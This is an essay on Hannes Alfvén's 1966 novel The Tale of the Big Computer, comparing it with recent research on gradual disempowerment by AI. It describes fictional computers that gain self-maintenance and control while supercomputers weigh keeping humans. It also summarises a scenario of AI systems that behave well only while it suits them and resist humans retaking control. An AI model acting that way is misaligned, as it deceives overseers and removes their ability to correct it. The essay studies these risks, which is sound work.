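# Hannes Alfvén's The Tale of the Big Computer and the gradual disempowerment of humans

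## Alfvén, his book and the computers of 1966

*The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) is a short satirical novel that the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson. It is written as a history book from the far future. The historian explains how people handed their work, laws and government over to computers bit by bit, mostly with relief, until the computers could manage without them. The machines never revolt, which makes the book an early depiction of what researchers in 2025 called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

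Data machines, the book's usual term for computers, begin as calculating aids and go on to take over offices, factories, schools, courts, medicine and finally government, while people live more and more comfortably. Then the worldwide computer network fails, and most people die of hunger and cold within a year, in what the historian calls the Great Disaster. The survivors rebuild civilisation with tools from museums and put much of the blame for the collapse on human lust for power. This time they let computers repair and build other computers, which supercomputers (each about a hundred linked machines) can do without any human help. At the end the supercomputers are working out whether society can still afford to keep human beings, and the historian looks forward to the answer.

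Alfvén (1908–1995) earned his doctorate at 24 and became a full professor at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, at 32, according to an obituary on MacTutor, an online archive. He worked in plasma physics, the study of electrically charged gases such as those in the solar wind and the northern lights, and won the Nobel Prize for it in 1970, four years after the novel. Swedes also knew him as a disarmament campaigner and a critic of the country's energy policy, Anna Lundh notes in *The Tale of the Big Computer*, her 2011 Triple Canopy essay about the book and an opera that was nearly made from it.

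The book began as a bedtime story. Alfvén's daughter Inger, also a writer, wanted something new to read to her five-year-old son Gabriel, who was tired of Winnie the Pooh, and she asked her father to write it. According to Lundh, the first draft was useless. In it, two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the future of society in flat, technical dialogue. Inger told her father to rethink the whole thing. He dropped the characters and told the story as a look back from the future, a device he remembered from an old and unsuccessful German novel, and finished it in a few summer months. As a result, the book has no characters to sympathise with and relies entirely on its historian narrator.

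Bonniers published the book in late autumn 1966 as *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen*. Reviewers immediately suspected that the author's name was a pseudonym, and one speculated that the author worked in a computer laboratory. The pseudonym's first name, Olof, was one of Alfvén's middle names, and his identity stayed secret for only a few weeks. He had used a pseudonym to keep the tale separate from his physics. He had read Orwell and Huxley and disliked how such writers mixed science and invention so that readers could not tell them apart.

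Naomi Walford's English translation appeared in 1968 as *The Tale of the Big Computer* in New York and *The Great Computer* in London, and again in 1969 as a paperback called *The End of Man?* The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Johannesson, Olof* gives the London title as *The Big Computer* in one place, but its list of editions and the Nobel Prize Museum both give *The Great Computer*. A German translation followed in 1970. In Sweden there was a paperback in 1969, a new edition from Pilgrim Press in 1986 or 1987 (sources differ) and an illustrated edition in 2016. Johan Fredrikzon, a historian of technology at KTH, dates the Pilgrim Press edition to 1987 in a list of editions he compiled for an appeal on the funding site Manifund (2024).

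### What a computer was

Few Swedes dealt directly with computers in 1966. The machines filled whole rooms and cost so much that only the armed forces, large companies and state agencies could buy them. *Maktens maskiner* ("the machines of power"), a history of how Sweden used them by Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues (2024), takes its title from this. The ordinary Swedish word for a computer was *datamaskin*, "data machine", which Alfvén used in his title. In 1968 a professor, Börje Langefors, proposed shortening it to *dator*, modelled on *motor*. The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* adopted the short form a year later, and it replaced *datamaskin* within a few years.

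His chapter "The Earliest Data-Processing Machines" is a fair description of the equipment. An operator typed figures and instructions on a machine that punched holes in a paper tape. An input unit read the tape's contents into the memory. A control unit then fetched the instructions one by one, an arithmetic unit carried them out, and a printer delivered the result. Alfvén explains that the computer was more than a calculating machine because it could compare two figures and choose its next step based on the outcome.

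Kaijser and colleagues describe what such machines were for. The engineering company Asea bought a powerful IBM computer in the early 1960s to plan materials and production for its many workshops from one place. It wanted to reduce the workshops' stocks of half-finished parts and to replace skilled workers. For the air force, engineers developed Stril 60, a control system meant to detect attacking aircraft by radar several hundred kilometres outside Swedish airspace, track every plane on both sides and direct Swedish fighters to meet the attack. In the second half of the decade the state railway, SJ, introduced one system to locate each of the country's 50,000 goods wagons and another to book seats and berths without double-booking. Some projects went badly, such as the authorities' attempt to put a computer in every county to help with taxes. Sweden also built its own computers. Datasaabs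 Vänner's *Tema Flyg* recounts how the aircraft maker Saab finished a fully transistorised computer in 1960 and went on to develop a civil model, the D21.

Alfvén's first chapters on automation stay close to this world of bookkeeping, stock control and factory scheduling. In Kaijser and colleagues' history, though, computers served the people at the top, who used them to understand their own organisations better and direct them from the centre. In Alfvén's book, the people at the top lose their work to computers as well. He also wrote it before the Swedish debate about privacy, lost jobs and the vulnerability of computer systems, which broke out only in the 1970s.

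### A historian who is pleased with everything

The historian describes each loss as an improvement. In "The New Jurisprudence" computers pass sentence, and a convicted person may appeal by finding an error in the miles of punched tape from the trial. "Thus justice was guaranteed," the historian writes. In "Health Factories" patients go in as raw material and come out as healthy people, apart from some unfortunate waste products, which the historian considers inevitable in any kind of manufacture. Nobody in the book points out anything wrong with this, so the reader has to notice it and guess what Alfvén thinks.

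Guessing what Alfvén himself thought is harder than in most satire, because the historian is sometimes right and readers can't simply reverse every judgement. In the chapter "Pre-Computer Man" the historian remarks that ordinary people had by then stopped clubbing each other to death, and that only "gangsters, politicians, and soldiers" still killed, with far better tools. This is barely disguised as anything but the view of Alfvén, who campaigned for disarmament. His own opinion also shows in the long comic chapter on big cities, whose noise and exhaust fumes he evidently hated. The scholars of the future cannot explain how these cities originated, and one theory is that people were copying termite heaps.

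The hardest case is the "Sociological Complexity Theorem", a supposed mathematical proof that human brains, even many together, are too slow to organise a changing society. The historian compares the problem to a three-day weather forecast that takes more than three days to calculate. By the time a government has studied a problem, chosen a measure and put it into effect, technology has changed the problem. The theorem is a joke that makes a serious observation about governments, and Alfvén may well have half believed it.

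The book's cheerful tone changes in the chapter "Society Ceases to Function". After the Great Disaster the lakes clear, wild animals multiply, "and with the extinction of electric lights the stars came out". The detail about the stars seems to reflect Alfvén's work as an astrophysicist.

The text contains evidence both for and against the historian being a computer. The historian writes about "man" from the outside, compares living humans to parasites and wonders "whether our society can afford mankind". But the historian also mentions what "all of us when touring" have seen in the ruined cities, and in the last chapter can only guess what the supercomputers will decide about mankind, and when, which would be odd for a machine on the same network. The chapter "PSC Circuits" describes imaginary brain circuits behind judgement and initiative, which computers also acquire. It remarks that people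 found it difficult to tell whether a man or a computer had written a given historical thesis, which looks like a playful hint about the historian's own identity.

Readers disagree about whether the historian is a computer or a human. Lundh and Fredrikzon take the historian for a computer, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the history as written by "a Computer (or perhaps by a human)". According to Andersson's *The nuclear reactor that turned into an opera stage*, Leif Handberg of KTH told the student magazine Osqledaren that a reader cannot know. The best clue is the libretto that Alfvén and Inger drafted for the planned opera. They gave the narrator a column headed "Olof Johannesson" and intended the part for a synthetic computer voice, so Alfvén was content for the historian to be a machine, at least on stage. The answer changes the meaning of the book's last line, "We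 shall all live happily ever after." If the historian is a computer, the "we" may not include any people, whereas a human historian would be making one more act of trust while the supercomputers are still calculating.

Alfvén's reported remarks outside the book do not settle what he meant. According to Andersson, his afterword to the later Swedish edition tells how the book was to become an opera. At a press conference in September 1967, he and the composer talked about how computers would relieve people of chores and eventually of thinking. This is close to the language of the book's historian, and Alfvén may have been playing the part. Triple Canopy's essay concludes that the book avoids any clear position for or against technology. Fredrikzon reads it as a warning from a man who feared what computers would do to people's understanding of themselves, though not computers as such. The warning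 seems the better reading, since the courts and the health factories are too grim for a neutral author. But the warning is mostly about people, both the officials who cling to power and everyone else who is ready to be relieved of effort.

### Earlier works

Many of these ideas were in print before 1966. Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines", which a New Zealand newspaper printed in 1863, treats machines as a line of evolution that will overtake its makers, and predicts that people will stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) adds a country that destroyed its machines to prevent this. Alfvén's historian also mentions horses, but as reassurance that computers will surely be as considerate as the people who kept a few horses after the engine came. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in separate rooms, meet by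 screen and press buttons for every need, until the machine that serves them fails and nobody can mend it. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work, but he conceded that it might last only until machines could do the thinking alone. Alfvén calls the period in which humans and computers need each other the symbiotic age, and in his story it ends when the computers stop needing the humans. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1950 that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment, and in 1960 that a fast machine might carry out a badly chosen purpose before anyone could stop it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer ones, and called the result an "intelligence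 explosion". Fredrikzon sees a creeping version of Good's idea in the novel, which is partly fair, but Alfvén's supercomputers mostly build more computers and the historian never describes a runaway. It is unclear whether Alfvén had read any of these authors. His own contribution is the account of how one institution after another gives way for sensible administrative reasons.

### Reception

The book was an instant success in Sweden. The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl, who had already written a celebrated space opera, probably read it in hospital after a heart attack, and wrote to Alfvén that it had excited him. Alfvén doubted that anyone could put the future on stage, but agreed on condition that he and Inger write the libretto. The Royal Opera in Stockholm commissioned the work for the 1969–70 season. Blomdahl planned a large choir, no arias, and tape recorders partly controlled by cosmic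 radiation, so that each night would sound different. In the summer of 1968 he rang Alfvén to say he was ready to start composing, but he died of a second heart attack that evening.

In West Germany the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein used the book in 1973 to open a public discussion about the future role of computers. He later had a strong influence on German legislation on data privacy and computer security, but how much the novel contributed to that is unknown.

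The opera was eventually made, with new music. Åsa and Carl Unander-Scharin wrote and staged *The Tale of the Great Computing Machine* for the hall of Sweden's first nuclear reactor, 25 metres under KTH, where it opened on 1 December 2022. Towards the end, two robots take over the instruments that human musicians play at the start. The opera returns to the hall on 17 September 2027, according to KTH's *The Tale*.

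In KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén's visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future*, Handberg, who initiated the production, called the book a cult classic in Silicon Valley but offered no evidence. Fredrikzon, who was seeking money to republish it, describes it as largely forgotten outside Scandinavia. Since 2024 he has been trying to bring it back into print in English as a pioneering work on existential risk, meaning danger to the survival of humanity. He argues that the humans in it face no hostile machines and simply stop being needed. The label fits a little loosely, because the historian thinks total extinction unlikely and the mass death in the middle of the story comes from a breakdown. A note dated 7 November on the Manifund appeal reports interest from Stanford University Press. In early December 2026, Fredrikzon's staff page, KTH's *Johan Fredrikzon*, listed no new edition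 among his published and forthcoming books.

People in the debate about AI still read the novel. In November 2026 the Norwegian newspaper *Morgenbladet* ran a six-page profile of Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. Häggström (2026), in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, reprints the profile's opening, in which the reporters are thinking about Alfvén's book as they drive to his country house. They admit they are late because they have been slavishly following their phone's spoken directions and long ago lost the ability to navigate by road signs.

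## How people hand over control in the story

The handover begins with arithmetic. In the chapter "The Earliest Data-Processing Machines", a hundred picked accountants race a computer through a complicated series of calculations. The computer prints its answer before they are halfway through, and when they finish, their answer is wrong. Mathematicians then let computers recalculate tables that had taken centuries to compile. The mathematicians still choose the problems and interpret the results, but they have to queue for a free machine, and over time the computers take the lead.

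Factories and offices follow in "Automation by the Computer". Computers keep the books, make payments and warn when stocks run low. Then they synchronise the factory machines until raw material becomes finished goods without any workers. Firms retrain the workers as maintenance men and the clerks as programmers, so there is no unemployment to protest about. The old friction between workers and office staff ends because neither group exists any more. The retraining has consequences later, since most of the later reforms also add to the number of people who look after computers or reorganise somebody else's work.

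### The company manager

Alfvén tells the story of the company manager in the most detail. At first the manager decides whether to close a department, buy machinery or hire people. In a big firm the consequences are too complicated to work out, so he mostly guesses. If he guesses well he gains a reputation for astuteness, and if he guesses badly the firm may go bankrupt.

The computer already holds the firm's accounts, so it can calculate what each course of action would earn. Suppose it forecasts a loss for one, a slight gain for another and a large profit for a third. The manager naturally picks the third, the computer sends the necessary signals to the factory, and the business expands. He is greatly relieved that he no longer has to guess, but he has to take the forecasts on trust because "the calculation was far too complex for him to check".

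The only step left in the decision is to pick the highest of three figures, which the computer can do in less than a microsecond. Managers start leaving decisions to it when they are on holiday or travelling. A manager could take the job back on his return but would have no reason to, since he would pick the same figure.

The manager is supposed to spend the time he saves on looking ahead and thinking of new proposals, which still matters because the computer can only choose among the proposals it receives. But technical articles and catalogues arrive faster than anyone can read them, so computers sort them, select suitable machines and work out the cost of buying them. Computers also track raw material prices and the booms and slumps in sales. Once computers do the buying, salesmen can't win orders with charm, and the selling firm has to automate too: "Only a computer could out-talk a computer."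 Finally the computers propose new ventures and start them without waiting for the manager, who can't follow their work well enough to supervise it. He and the board still go on business trips. The historian welcomes the change because managers' ideas no longer limit the rate of progress.

The manager or the board could have stopped this at almost any point. The best moment was probably when the manager found he couldn't check the forecasts, since every later step depends on trusting them. Once computers begin trading with each other, a single firm that refused would be sending a human buyer to deal with other firms' sales computers. By then, reversing the change would presumably take a law or an agreement among many firms, and nobody in the book suggests either.

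### Schools, courts and hospitals

The teletotal, a home terminal that combines telephone, radio and three-dimensional television, extends the process to private life. People work and shop from home, and the offices, shops and cities empty. Board members attend meetings from their armchairs, and a central computer inserts their pictures into a stored image of a board room. A member who seems to be listening with interest may be drinking coffee and reading the paper.

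Schools move onto the teletotal as well. Pupils can call up any fact from the central library's computers at any moment, so reformers see less and less reason to teach facts. A series of reforms ends in the "nullity school", where pupils learn only what they want to and may "renounce their right to any learning whatsoever". Compulsory schooling then disappears. The historian considers this democratic, because it closes the gap between people who know things and people who don't. Young people gain their freedom and everyone gains access to all knowledge, but fewer and fewer people can do anything without looking it up. The teachers, who might have been expected to object, now have jobs organising, programming and servicing the new system.

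In "The New Jurisprudence" the law changes so quickly that printed law books would need revision every month or so. Legislators instead feed the laws into computers, which pass sentence about a second after receiving the evidence. Ordinary people had long been unable to understand the law, but lawyers still had to, and this was the last limit on its complexity. Without lawyers, the law can become as intricate as the computers can handle. People can still appeal if they find an error in the trial tapes, but this right is useless in practice because nobody could read miles of punched tape.

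The police benefit greatly from the minitotal, the wrist version of the teletotal. Its contact with the nearest radio station reveals where the wearer is. The authorities make it compulsory, and an alarm sounds if anyone tries to take it off. A computer uses it to test people's psychology several times a year, and the authorities intern anyone who seems likely to commit a crime until their results improve. Offences in each category fall, but the number of categories grows so fast that total crime rises and society needs more legal computers. The historian is thankful that no dictatorship ever had such a device.

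Automated health factories replace the hospitals and their staff. The historian explains that doctors, teachers and other intellectuals were easy to remove once progressive opinion wanted them gone, because they were "awkward and quarrelsome" and few in number. The reforms affect one group at a time, and everyone else has something to gain.

### The theorem and the government

Governments still exist at this stage but no longer lead. In "The New Constitution", society develops the same way under conservative, liberal and communist governments. A government takes about five years to notice a change and another five to respond, so its measures come ten years late and usually do harm.

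The historian explains this with the Sociological Complexity Theorem, the supposed proof that human brains are too slow to organise a changing society. It starts from the requirement that a society be stable enough to avoid war, yet progressive enough to keep improving people's lives, because otherwise they will revolt. The leaders of a static society can manage this, since they have time to study it, try a measure and adjust. In a fast-changing society, the situation may call for the opposite measure by the time the first takes effect. Many brains working together could in principle keep up, but they have to communicate by speech and writing, which is slow, and organisations work worse as they grow. The historian compares the old social reformers to inventors who tried to fly by muscle power before there were engines.

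The historian praises the proof as mathematically cogent but never gives it. Even if it is sound, it shows only that people are too slow, not that computers will organise society the way people would want. The historian also never considers slowing technical change to a speed governments could manage. The handover makes the original problem worse, because society develops "much more quickly" once the government has gone. The first society that computers run ends in the worst disaster in the book, although the theorem is supposed to explain how they made possible a society free from the fear of unspeakable disaster.

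Government ends through an administrative reform. Its main remaining task is to find compromises between interest groups, and computers do this better. Technicians propose a new computer to reorganise the administration, connected to the machines of parliament and the civil service. The ministers are busy staying in power and fail to see from the wiring diagram that the computer will replace them, and the technicians never get the chance to explain it in detail. The ministers could stop the plan simply by refusing it, but they approve it. When they discover that they have abolished themselves, they try to regain power, but none of them knows how to program a computer.

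As a consolation to the ministers, the machine that replaced them gets a gilt frame, a large crown and the inscription "H. M. Government Machine". They are allowed to sign their names once on each mile of its tape and travel around making speeches about its wise measures. Later its functions move to other computers, and the gilded machine only produces tape for the ministers to sign.

Parliament, by contrast, grows. Its sessions take place by teletotal, so it has room for any number of members, and people begin to find it undemocratic that only some citizens have seats. A new constitution, the Complete Freedom Democracy, gives every citizen a seat and the right to speak. To save time, the speeches go out on many channels at once, so nobody can hear them all. The teletotal then rings to call everyone to vote.

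Computers prepare all the proposals, and most citizens can't follow them. A new rule lists the proposal that the computers rank highest as Proposal No. 1. People come to find even pressing a button to vote a nuisance, so they fit their teletotals with an automatic voter, which votes yes to No. 1 and no to everything else. Anyone may switch it off and vote for No. 2 or No. 3 without penalty. The historian points out that members of the old parliaments seldom dared to vote against their party.

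In principle, the citizens could stop this development on any voting day. Alfvén makes a serious joke of this by leaving the right to vote intact and taking away only people's reasons for using it. A citizen who rebelled would still be choosing from a list that computers had drawn up, and would need thousands of others to switch off their automatic voters on the same day and vote for the same alternative.

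Some of the benefits are large. In "The Abolition of War" computers find settlements that all sides can accept, the world disarms, and people talk across borders through instant translation. The tradeoff is a worldwide administrative network. A later invention, the neurototal, is a pea-sized implant that connects a person's nerves to the network. Conservative groups do openly oppose it, calling it a violation of personal integrity. It spreads slowly, but mainly because people need long training to use it well.

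### The Great Disaster

One day the teletotal goes dead. It comes back, reports some faults, shows confused pictures and goes dead again. People order food and receive the usual acknowledgement, but no food arrives. Then the lights and electric heating fail, apparently at the same moment all over the world. At first people joke about it with their neighbours, but within about forty-eight hours they are hungry, thirsty and, in cold countries, freezing.

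The factories and power stations are undamaged but idle, because the computers that direct them have no electricity and the power stations produce none without instructions from those computers. People disconnect the automatic controls and get some generators and factories running, but the factories soon run out of raw materials from other factories that are still idle. Then the power stations stop too, for lack of spare parts. Without computers, nobody can work out which one to restart first. The failed restarts support Fredrikzon's description, in his Manifund (2024) appeal for a new edition, of a society whose connected systems grow more complex in stages until people can practically no longer oversee or maintain them.

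Most people die within a year. More survive in the tropics, where fruit grows wild. Elsewhere, people who had gardened, fished or hunted as a hobby have the best chance. Farming can't feed the rest, because food had mostly come from factories and the few remaining farms need power. The nullity school has also left people ignorant. According to "The Rebirth of Culture", this ignorance is the greatest obstacle to recovery, because the knowledge people need is inside computers they can't switch on.

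The chapter "Causes of Catastrophe" offers several explanations:

- **Unstable central control.** A few central computers steered production and distribution for the whole world, and so elaborate a system tends to oscillate. One of them may have sent a faulty signal that cut off its own power, after which it could not send the correction.
- **Diverted computers.** In an emergency the central computers could requisition others from their normal jobs to help solve the problem. They may have taken the ones that ran the power supply by mistake, which caused more faults and so more emergencies.
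- **A fight between administrators.** The experts who organised everyone else out of work had nobody left to abolish except each other. Rival factions tried to seize the central computers and disrupt each other's systems.
- **Parkinson's Law.** This was the British writer C. Northcote Parkinson's half-serious observation that government departments grow regardless of how much work they have. A society in which everybody ends up as a bureaucrat must eventually grind to a halt.

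The fight between administrators reveals that a civil service department had been growing throughout the Complete Freedom Democracy, which the historian had presented as a society in which nobody could oppress anyone. The department had absorbed power as it reorganised one group after another, and the number of programmers and maintenance staff had grown with it. Alfvén compares the department's members to shipwrecked sailors who have run out of food and each know that someone will have to start the cannibalism. To prepare for the struggle, they connect more and more factories directly to the central computers. The battle consists of signals and may have lasted less than a second. The citizens had given up control some time before the computers fully had it, and in between, the people who ran the computers held it.

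These explanations are compatible, since a network that the administrators had centralised for their own purposes would also be more likely to fail by accident. The historian admits that the evidence was lost in the chaos and that nobody ever proved the bureaucratic theory. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction summarises the plot as a disaster caused by human intervention, which is the survivors' verdict but goes further than the chapter does. By the last chapter, the historian also states as fact that human lust for power caused the disaster.

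### The survivors remove themselves

The survivors have more power over computers than anyone since the first laboratory, because the machines don't run until people repair them and people have learned to live without them. At first they use this power carefully, avoiding automation for its own sake and keeping a close watch on bureaucracy. But a much smaller share of the people than of the computers survived the disaster, so there are now too few people to maintain the many machines.

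Computers therefore take over their own maintenance. Each one has a unit that finds faulty parts and orders replacements from a computer factory, and other computers direct the delivery. This proves so easy that people wonder why nobody did it before. They discover that it was proposed long before the disaster and conclude that a clique of bureaucrats blocked it to protect their own position. The survivors take this selfish obstruction as proof that people can't be trusted, but it had also kept the computers dependent on human beings.

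The argument for the handover changes at this point. The Sociological Complexity Theorem held that people were too slow, which left room for a partnership in which computers supplied the speed. The survivors decide that the real failing is moral, which more computing power can't fix. "Man had to be excluded altogether from the more important organizational tasks," the historian writes. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, a study of the Swedish computer debate, reads the book as a warning against becoming enslaved under large and vulnerable computer systems. That fits the disaster well, but the survivors rebuild the large system and try to make it safe by taking the people out.

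Engineers still help to build new computers, and in "Supercomputers" this begins to look dangerous too, because they might panic in an emergency or go on strike. People first build elaborate computers that can build ordinary ones, but engineers still have to build the elaborate ones. The solution is the supercomputer, which can build more of the computers it consists of. When it has made a hundred, it links them into another supercomputer. Since computers also run the mines and the transport, they can now make new computers from ore without any human help. In making production safe from strikes, people give up their last means of control over the computers.

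In the historian's account, Alfvén's computers end up with power without wanting it. They have never had to compete for the electricity and maintenance they need, and the historian says they lack whatever circuits produce a lust for power. Some have imitation brain circuits that give them initiative. These circuits are useful for poetry and music, but they make computers unreliable, so machines that run important organisational matters should have none.

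### Whether society can afford mankind

In the last chapters people live comfortably, with light jobs that computers could easily do, plenty of amusements and no worries about the future. Huge factories run only to feed them and keep them in luxury. The supercomputers are working out how many people to keep, how quickly to reduce their numbers and whether to retain a human colony.

The historian finds two reasons for keeping some humans. The first is tradition, which the historian illustrates by comparing humans to horses. The comparison is less comforting than the historian intends, since only a fraction of the horses remained after the engine came, and they had no say in how many. The second is insurance, because after the Great Disaster people started again with museum tools and eventually brought the computers back. But this reason holds only if the supercomputers expect another catastrophe,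 and they may decide that society is now safe.

People might also endanger the computers, but the historian explains why a revolt would fail. People have already given computers control of all production, which would stop automatically if anyone rebelled, and of communications, so an uprising could only be local. People also think too slowly to outmanoeuvre the computers, and disabling them would bring on a second Great Disaster. Besides, people are deeply grateful and don't want to revolt. Schlock Value's *The End of Man?*, a reader's review of the 1969 paperback, complains that the back cover promised a "nightmare battle" between the survivors and the Big Computer that is nowhere in the book.

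Humans' weakness protects them a little, because the supercomputers have no need to get rid of them out of fear, but the cost of keeping them could still be a reason. The historian insists that even a very rich society has a moral duty to avoid waste, and so must ask whether it can afford mankind. The company manager once left the same kind of decision to his computer when he went on holiday. Now the supercomputers are comparing the alternatives, and nobody can check the calculation. The answer may take a long time or come "within the next few microseconds".

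## How the story compares with the 2025 argument for gradual disempowerment

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with a sudden takeover by one extremely capable system. Researchers developed the slower scenario, in which nobody seizes power, mainly between 2019 and 2025.

### From 2019 to 2024

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help a voter decide well. Machine learning widens this gap because it tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Companies, police forces and legislatures that rely on it produce figures that keep improving but become less meaningful. People correct the measures until this becomes too complicated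 for them. Because they are getting richer in the meantime, they can't agree on whether anything is wrong. Any state that slows down also falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano adds a more violent version, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while it suits them. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then starts a chain of automation failures, and people depend on the machines too heavily to recover. Leaders might also lose control quietly, for instance when generals give an order and find that their forces ignore it. Alfvén's ministers, who go on signing the tape of a machine that no longer governs, are in much the same position. All this assumes that researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not simply take control back later, because by then almost everyone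 doing anything in the world would be an AI system, and these systems would oppose the change.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, includes a story much like Alfvén's chapter on the company manager. Firms buy "management assistant" software to recommend profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and it spreads through companies, sometimes as far up as the chief executive. Living standards rise, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Some firms insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their automated rivals' prices and soon fall behind.

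Critch and Russell describe automated firms that deal mostly with each other because it is quicker. Eventually a group of these firms in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, forming a closed loop called a production web. The firms have no commercial reason to look after people, and by the time everyone agrees that the firms are doing harm, people need them too much to shut them down. Alfvén's computers close a similar loop when they start to mine their own raw materials and build their own successors.

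Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the slower danger an accumulative catastrophe, as distinct from a decisive one, which is a single abrupt event. Smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and lost jobs, wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared because AI systems maintain themselves.

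### The argument of January 2025

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system schemes for power. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People exert explicit control when they deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because the institutions can't run without their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit control at least as important, but easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

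In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Human labour therefore accounts for most of the economy's output, and most of that output is for people to consume. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move on to others. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would then become slower than their rivals. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend on what they want.

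The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, such an ideology could outlast the people it ruins.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, have less need to listen to their citizens because they hardly tax them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Automating the police and army would also remove the people who can refuse orders, which would greatly reduce the threat of revolution.

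Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one often just moves the burden from one to the other. For example, if AI took most jobs, the government could tax the profits to pay everyone an income. This would solve the problem of poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer relied on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

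"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than ever, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet even their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. The case for the second outcome depends heavily on the paper's argument about the state, since a government that kept sharing out the profits could keep everyone fed indefinitely.

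### Four questions

Kulveit and colleagues survey earlier work in philosophy, economics and AI research without mentioning Alfvén. Critch and Russell credit Samuel Butler and the Czech writer Karel Čapek with the first warnings in fiction, and Kasirzadeh goes back to Butler, Alan Turing, Wiener and Good. Alfvén, a physicist, and Kulveit's group of AI researchers therefore probably reached similar ideas independently, nearly sixty years apart.

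| | Alfvén | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the handover? | Convenience, better results, and departments that grow by reorganising everyone else | Competition between firms and between states, as well as convenience |
| Why does no one stop it? | Most people gain from each step, and those who lose their work get new jobs | Those who hold back lose to those who don't, and AI profits buy political support |
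| What makes it irreversible? | Computers maintain and build themselves, and control production and communications | Institutions no longer need people, so votes, strikes and protests lose their force |
| What becomes of people? | They live in comfort while supercomputers work out how many to keep | They may live in comfort at first, and later lose even the necessities |

Some of the smaller details also match closely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes, as a sign of whether people can still follow it. Alfvén's historian celebrates the moment when laws no longer have to be simple enough for people to follow. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which is roughly the reasoning behind the nullity school.

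On culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" cites Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever although they have little influence in the states around them. In Alfvén's chapter "The Importance of Tradition", citizens revive dying languages, develop new dialects and go bowling on the disused highways while computers run the world's production and administration.

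### The officials who blocked the bill

The closest match is the clique of officials who blocked the bill for automatic maintenance, whom the historian mentions only to condemn. Alfvén writes that as long as they ran the maintenance service, "the data machines remained under their control, and this gave them a ...". This describes implicit control. The officials didn't have to win a vote or threaten anyone, because anyone who wanted the computers to run had to take them into account.

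Kulveit and colleagues make the same observation about governments, but they see it as a protection. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse. They also explain that a government might want to replace its officials with AI systems it can control, because such systems don't build up power of their own, take bribes or object on principle. Alfvén's survivors reason in the same way when they hand maintenance to the machines, and later the building of new computers.

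But the officials were protecting their own position, and rivalry among such administrators may have caused the Great Disaster. The reorganisers had also taken away nearly everyone else's old work, so humans were still in control but the public hardly had a say. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only that an institution staffed by large numbers of people can't neglect people altogether, even if its officials aren't good people. This protects the public much less when the staff are a small group with interests of their own.

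The survivors could also have dealt with that danger by running fewer computers and spreading the maintenance among more people. According to the chapter "The New Culture", the smaller population needed relatively few computers for production and distribution, but maintenance staff were short because people wanted to use all of the computers.

### Where the two accounts differ

Competition explains much of the handover to machines in the 2025 argument, but very little of it in Alfvén's book. In the book, a manager leaves decisions to the computer because he is on holiday, and citizens install automatic voters because voting is a nuisance. The main exception is the firms that have to automate their sales once their customers have automated their buying. The handover continues even after computers have abolished war and governments, when no country has a rival to fear.

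Alfvén relies instead on the growth of bureaucracy, as in Parkinson's Law, and this difference affects which remedies would work. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, which makes sense if rivalry pushes everyone forward. In Alfvén's world a treaty would change little, because people gladly give up control even when nobody is competing with them.

Alfvén also avoids mass unemployment by turning everyone into programmers and maintenance staff, so the book lacks the most concrete part of the 2025 argument, in which wages shrink and governments stop needing taxpayers. It also reverses the order of events. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to stop needing people's work first, and votes and purchases to lose their influence afterwards. Alfvén's citizens give up their votes in practice while many still have jobs looking after the computers. They have already lost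 the implicit control that comes from thought, because most can't follow the proposals, but they keep some of the control that comes from labour until the computers can maintain themselves.

By the last chapters, people do nothing that computers couldn't do, and they live on what the computers provide. This resembles the dependence on state income that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, except that people depend on a computer network instead of the state.

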